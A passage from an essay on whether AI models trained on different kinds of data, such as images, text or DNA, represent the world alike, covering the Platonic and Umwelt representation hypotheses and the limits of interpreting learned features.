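Labeling individual features is slow. Another approach compares whole networks to see whether learners with different inputs represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they increasingly do. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that capable models converge on the same representation because they are all modeling one reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. If the hypothesis is right, sensors matter less as models improve, and step 4 of the umwelt argument fails for the most capable machines. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but is about the numbers inside trained networks.

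To test whether models trained on different kinds of data represent things similarly, researchers need items that both models can receive in some form, such as 1,000 photographs with captions. They give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they find the ten others that each model places closest to it and count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbors by chance, since each list contains 10 of the other 999 items. Huh and colleagues used a measure of this type and reported that vision and language models agree more as they become more capable.

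Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) review later findings in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. Several results favor convergence. Networks with very different designs and training predict human brain activity about equally well, and Chen and Bonner found dimensions in vision networks that depend little on a network's design or task. Other results fit less well. Networks that predict the brain's responses to natural scenes can fail on artificial images, and better performance does not always bring a network closer to the brain. Agreement between networks and people is also rarely as high as agreement among people.

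Bosch and colleagues explain the agreement differently. Under their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, learners come to represent the world alike to the extent that they face the same constraints, including their senses, bodies, goals, resources and training data. Bosch and colleagues therefore expect *partial alignment*, in which some systems share some representations. On this view, some differences are systematic and useful because representations are adapted to particular needs. If all learners were instead converging on one best representation, any difference would be an error that better learners would correct.

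Bosch and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that differences are systematic:

- **Species.** Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor and humans have three. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that work as a compass based on the stars, and migratory birds detect the earth's magnetic field.
- **Individuals.** People disagree about the colors of the same photograph of a dress. Learning to read, or spending a childhood with Pokémon characters, gives rise to specialized areas in the brain.
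- **Networks.** Vision networks tend to rely on texture to recognize objects, while people rely more on shape. Networks with the same design also differ when training starts from different random numbers.

The evidence from species is the most relevant to sensors, but it cannot isolate the effect of sensors, because a shrimp differs from a person in almost every other way too. The other two kinds of evidence are mostly about learners that receive the same inputs. Two readers of the same book can have different brain responses to print, and two networks can learn different things from the same photographs. These examples support the claim that categories differ between learners, but not that new senses cause the difference.

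The best argument in the paper is about how researchers chose the networks they compared. People took the photographs, named the categories and wrote the text that vision and language models are trained on, so the models share what Bosch and colleagues call a human-centric Umwelt, which might explain why they agree. Bosch and colleagues suggest studying learners that rely on smell or echolocation, which would test the umwelt argument much better than photographs and captions do.

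In a footnote, Bosch and colleagues consider whether more capacity and data would eventually remove the differences. They lean toward thinking not, and write that a bee with a larger brain and more data still would not have human representations. They also predict that one enormous model combining every umwelt would need some way to select what matters to each creature, so only parts of it would be a good model of any one creature. These are opinions, not experimental results, and Bosch and colleagues say that neither discussion helps explain the observed differences.

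The bee in the footnote is also a poor guide to capable learners in general, because it never builds an instrument. People came to understand ultraviolet through instruments, without larger brains or new eyes, and would have learned far less about it from more visible light alone. A bee that could build cameras and exchange results with other bees might still see flowers in its own way, but it could work out what humans see.

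### Different representations and failed translations

People may be able to translate between two representations even if they score low on a measure of agreement. Suppose two networks each use one number to represent a star. One uses the star's surface temperature, and the other uses the wavelength at which it shines most strongly. Each number can be calculated from the other, because the wavelength is 2.9 millimeters divided by the temperature in kelvins.

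| Star | Temperature | Peak wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 kelvins | 967 nm |
| B | 6,000 kelvins | 483 nm |
| C | 10,000 kelvins | 290 nm |

For the network that uses temperature, star B's closest neighbor is A, because A and B differ by 3,000 kelvins while B and C differ by 4,000. For the network that uses wavelength, B's closest neighbor is C. A measure based on neighbors would show a disagreement, even though one division converts either representation exactly into the other.

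A high score doesn't guarantee understanding either. Many studies compare a network with a brain by fitting a mathematical mapping from one to the other. Bosch and colleagues warn that mappings with many adjustable numbers can hide important differences. Such mappings can also be useless as explanations. A simple mapping from one of Evo 2's lists of 4,096 numbers to one of ESM-2's lists of 320 would contain more than 1.3 million weights, and nobody could learn a concept by reading them, even if the mapping worked very well.

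Whether two learners represent something differently, whether a translation exists and whether people could learn it are three separate questions. The species that Bosch and colleagues describe clearly do represent things differently. But biologists have described the moth's compass and the bird's magnetic sense in ordinary scientific language, and engineers can measure both starlight and magnetic fields. Bosch and colleagues also note that echoes, vision, touch and whiskers can all indicate a solid object in the way. Their hypothesis allows for some shared representations like this, and it does not rule out humans understanding the others.

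### Designed instruments and learned features

These networks still differ in an important way from the instruments in the earlier history. Engineers design a transducer to respond to a particular quantity, and they know the physics that connects the quantity to the output. Anyone can look up which band the red in a satellite image stands for. A network's features come from training, and no reference lists what each one tracks. Researchers have to find that out, and they can get it wrong, as the scrambled spacers and the noisy genomes in the *LAMBDA* test suggest.

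There is good reason to doubt that the success of thermometers and radio telescopes will carry over to neural networks. The false-color image worked because its makers knew how they had chosen the colors. With a network, people may have to discover the category and how to translate it at the same time. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that finding the meaning of a feature still relies heavily on manual work by experts, which is a serious obstacle when a single layer has tens of thousands of features.

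However, the instruments that replace human senses here are as well understood as any others. Engineers designed the machines that read DNA, and they know what the letters stand for. Training only determines how the network groups the letters. The lack of a key is therefore a problem about categories, and it would be just as serious for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

People have also often used signals before they understood them. Fraunhofer used dark lines in the solar spectrum to measure glass, and astronomers studied green lines they attributed to nebulium, decades before anyone could explain either. Jocelyn Bell noticed the first pulsar as a patch of scruff on a chart. Even someone who designed an experiment could misunderstand what it measured, as Herschel did when he misread his graph.

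These astronomers could not alter a nebula to find out what its green lines depended on, but researchers can alter a network's activations and observe the effect. Simon and Zou examined three features that respond when the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, as it does in collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons. When they increased the features' activations at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places later, with weaker effects at further repeats. Increasing features that respond to glycine in general affected predictions only at the altered position.

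The astronomers had a different advantage in that they knew what quantity their instruments measured. Huggins did not know what produced the green lines, but he could report their positions on a wavelength scale that meant the same thing in every observatory, and Bowen could later compare them with the energy levels of oxygen. Even the unexplained dark bands in starlight have known wavelengths. An activation of 0.9 on feature 8,386, however, has a meaning only within one autoencoder, and a researcher who trained a new one might find no similar feature. For most of the features in a small protein model, researchers can measure how active each one is on any protein, but they do not yet know what quantity they are measuring.
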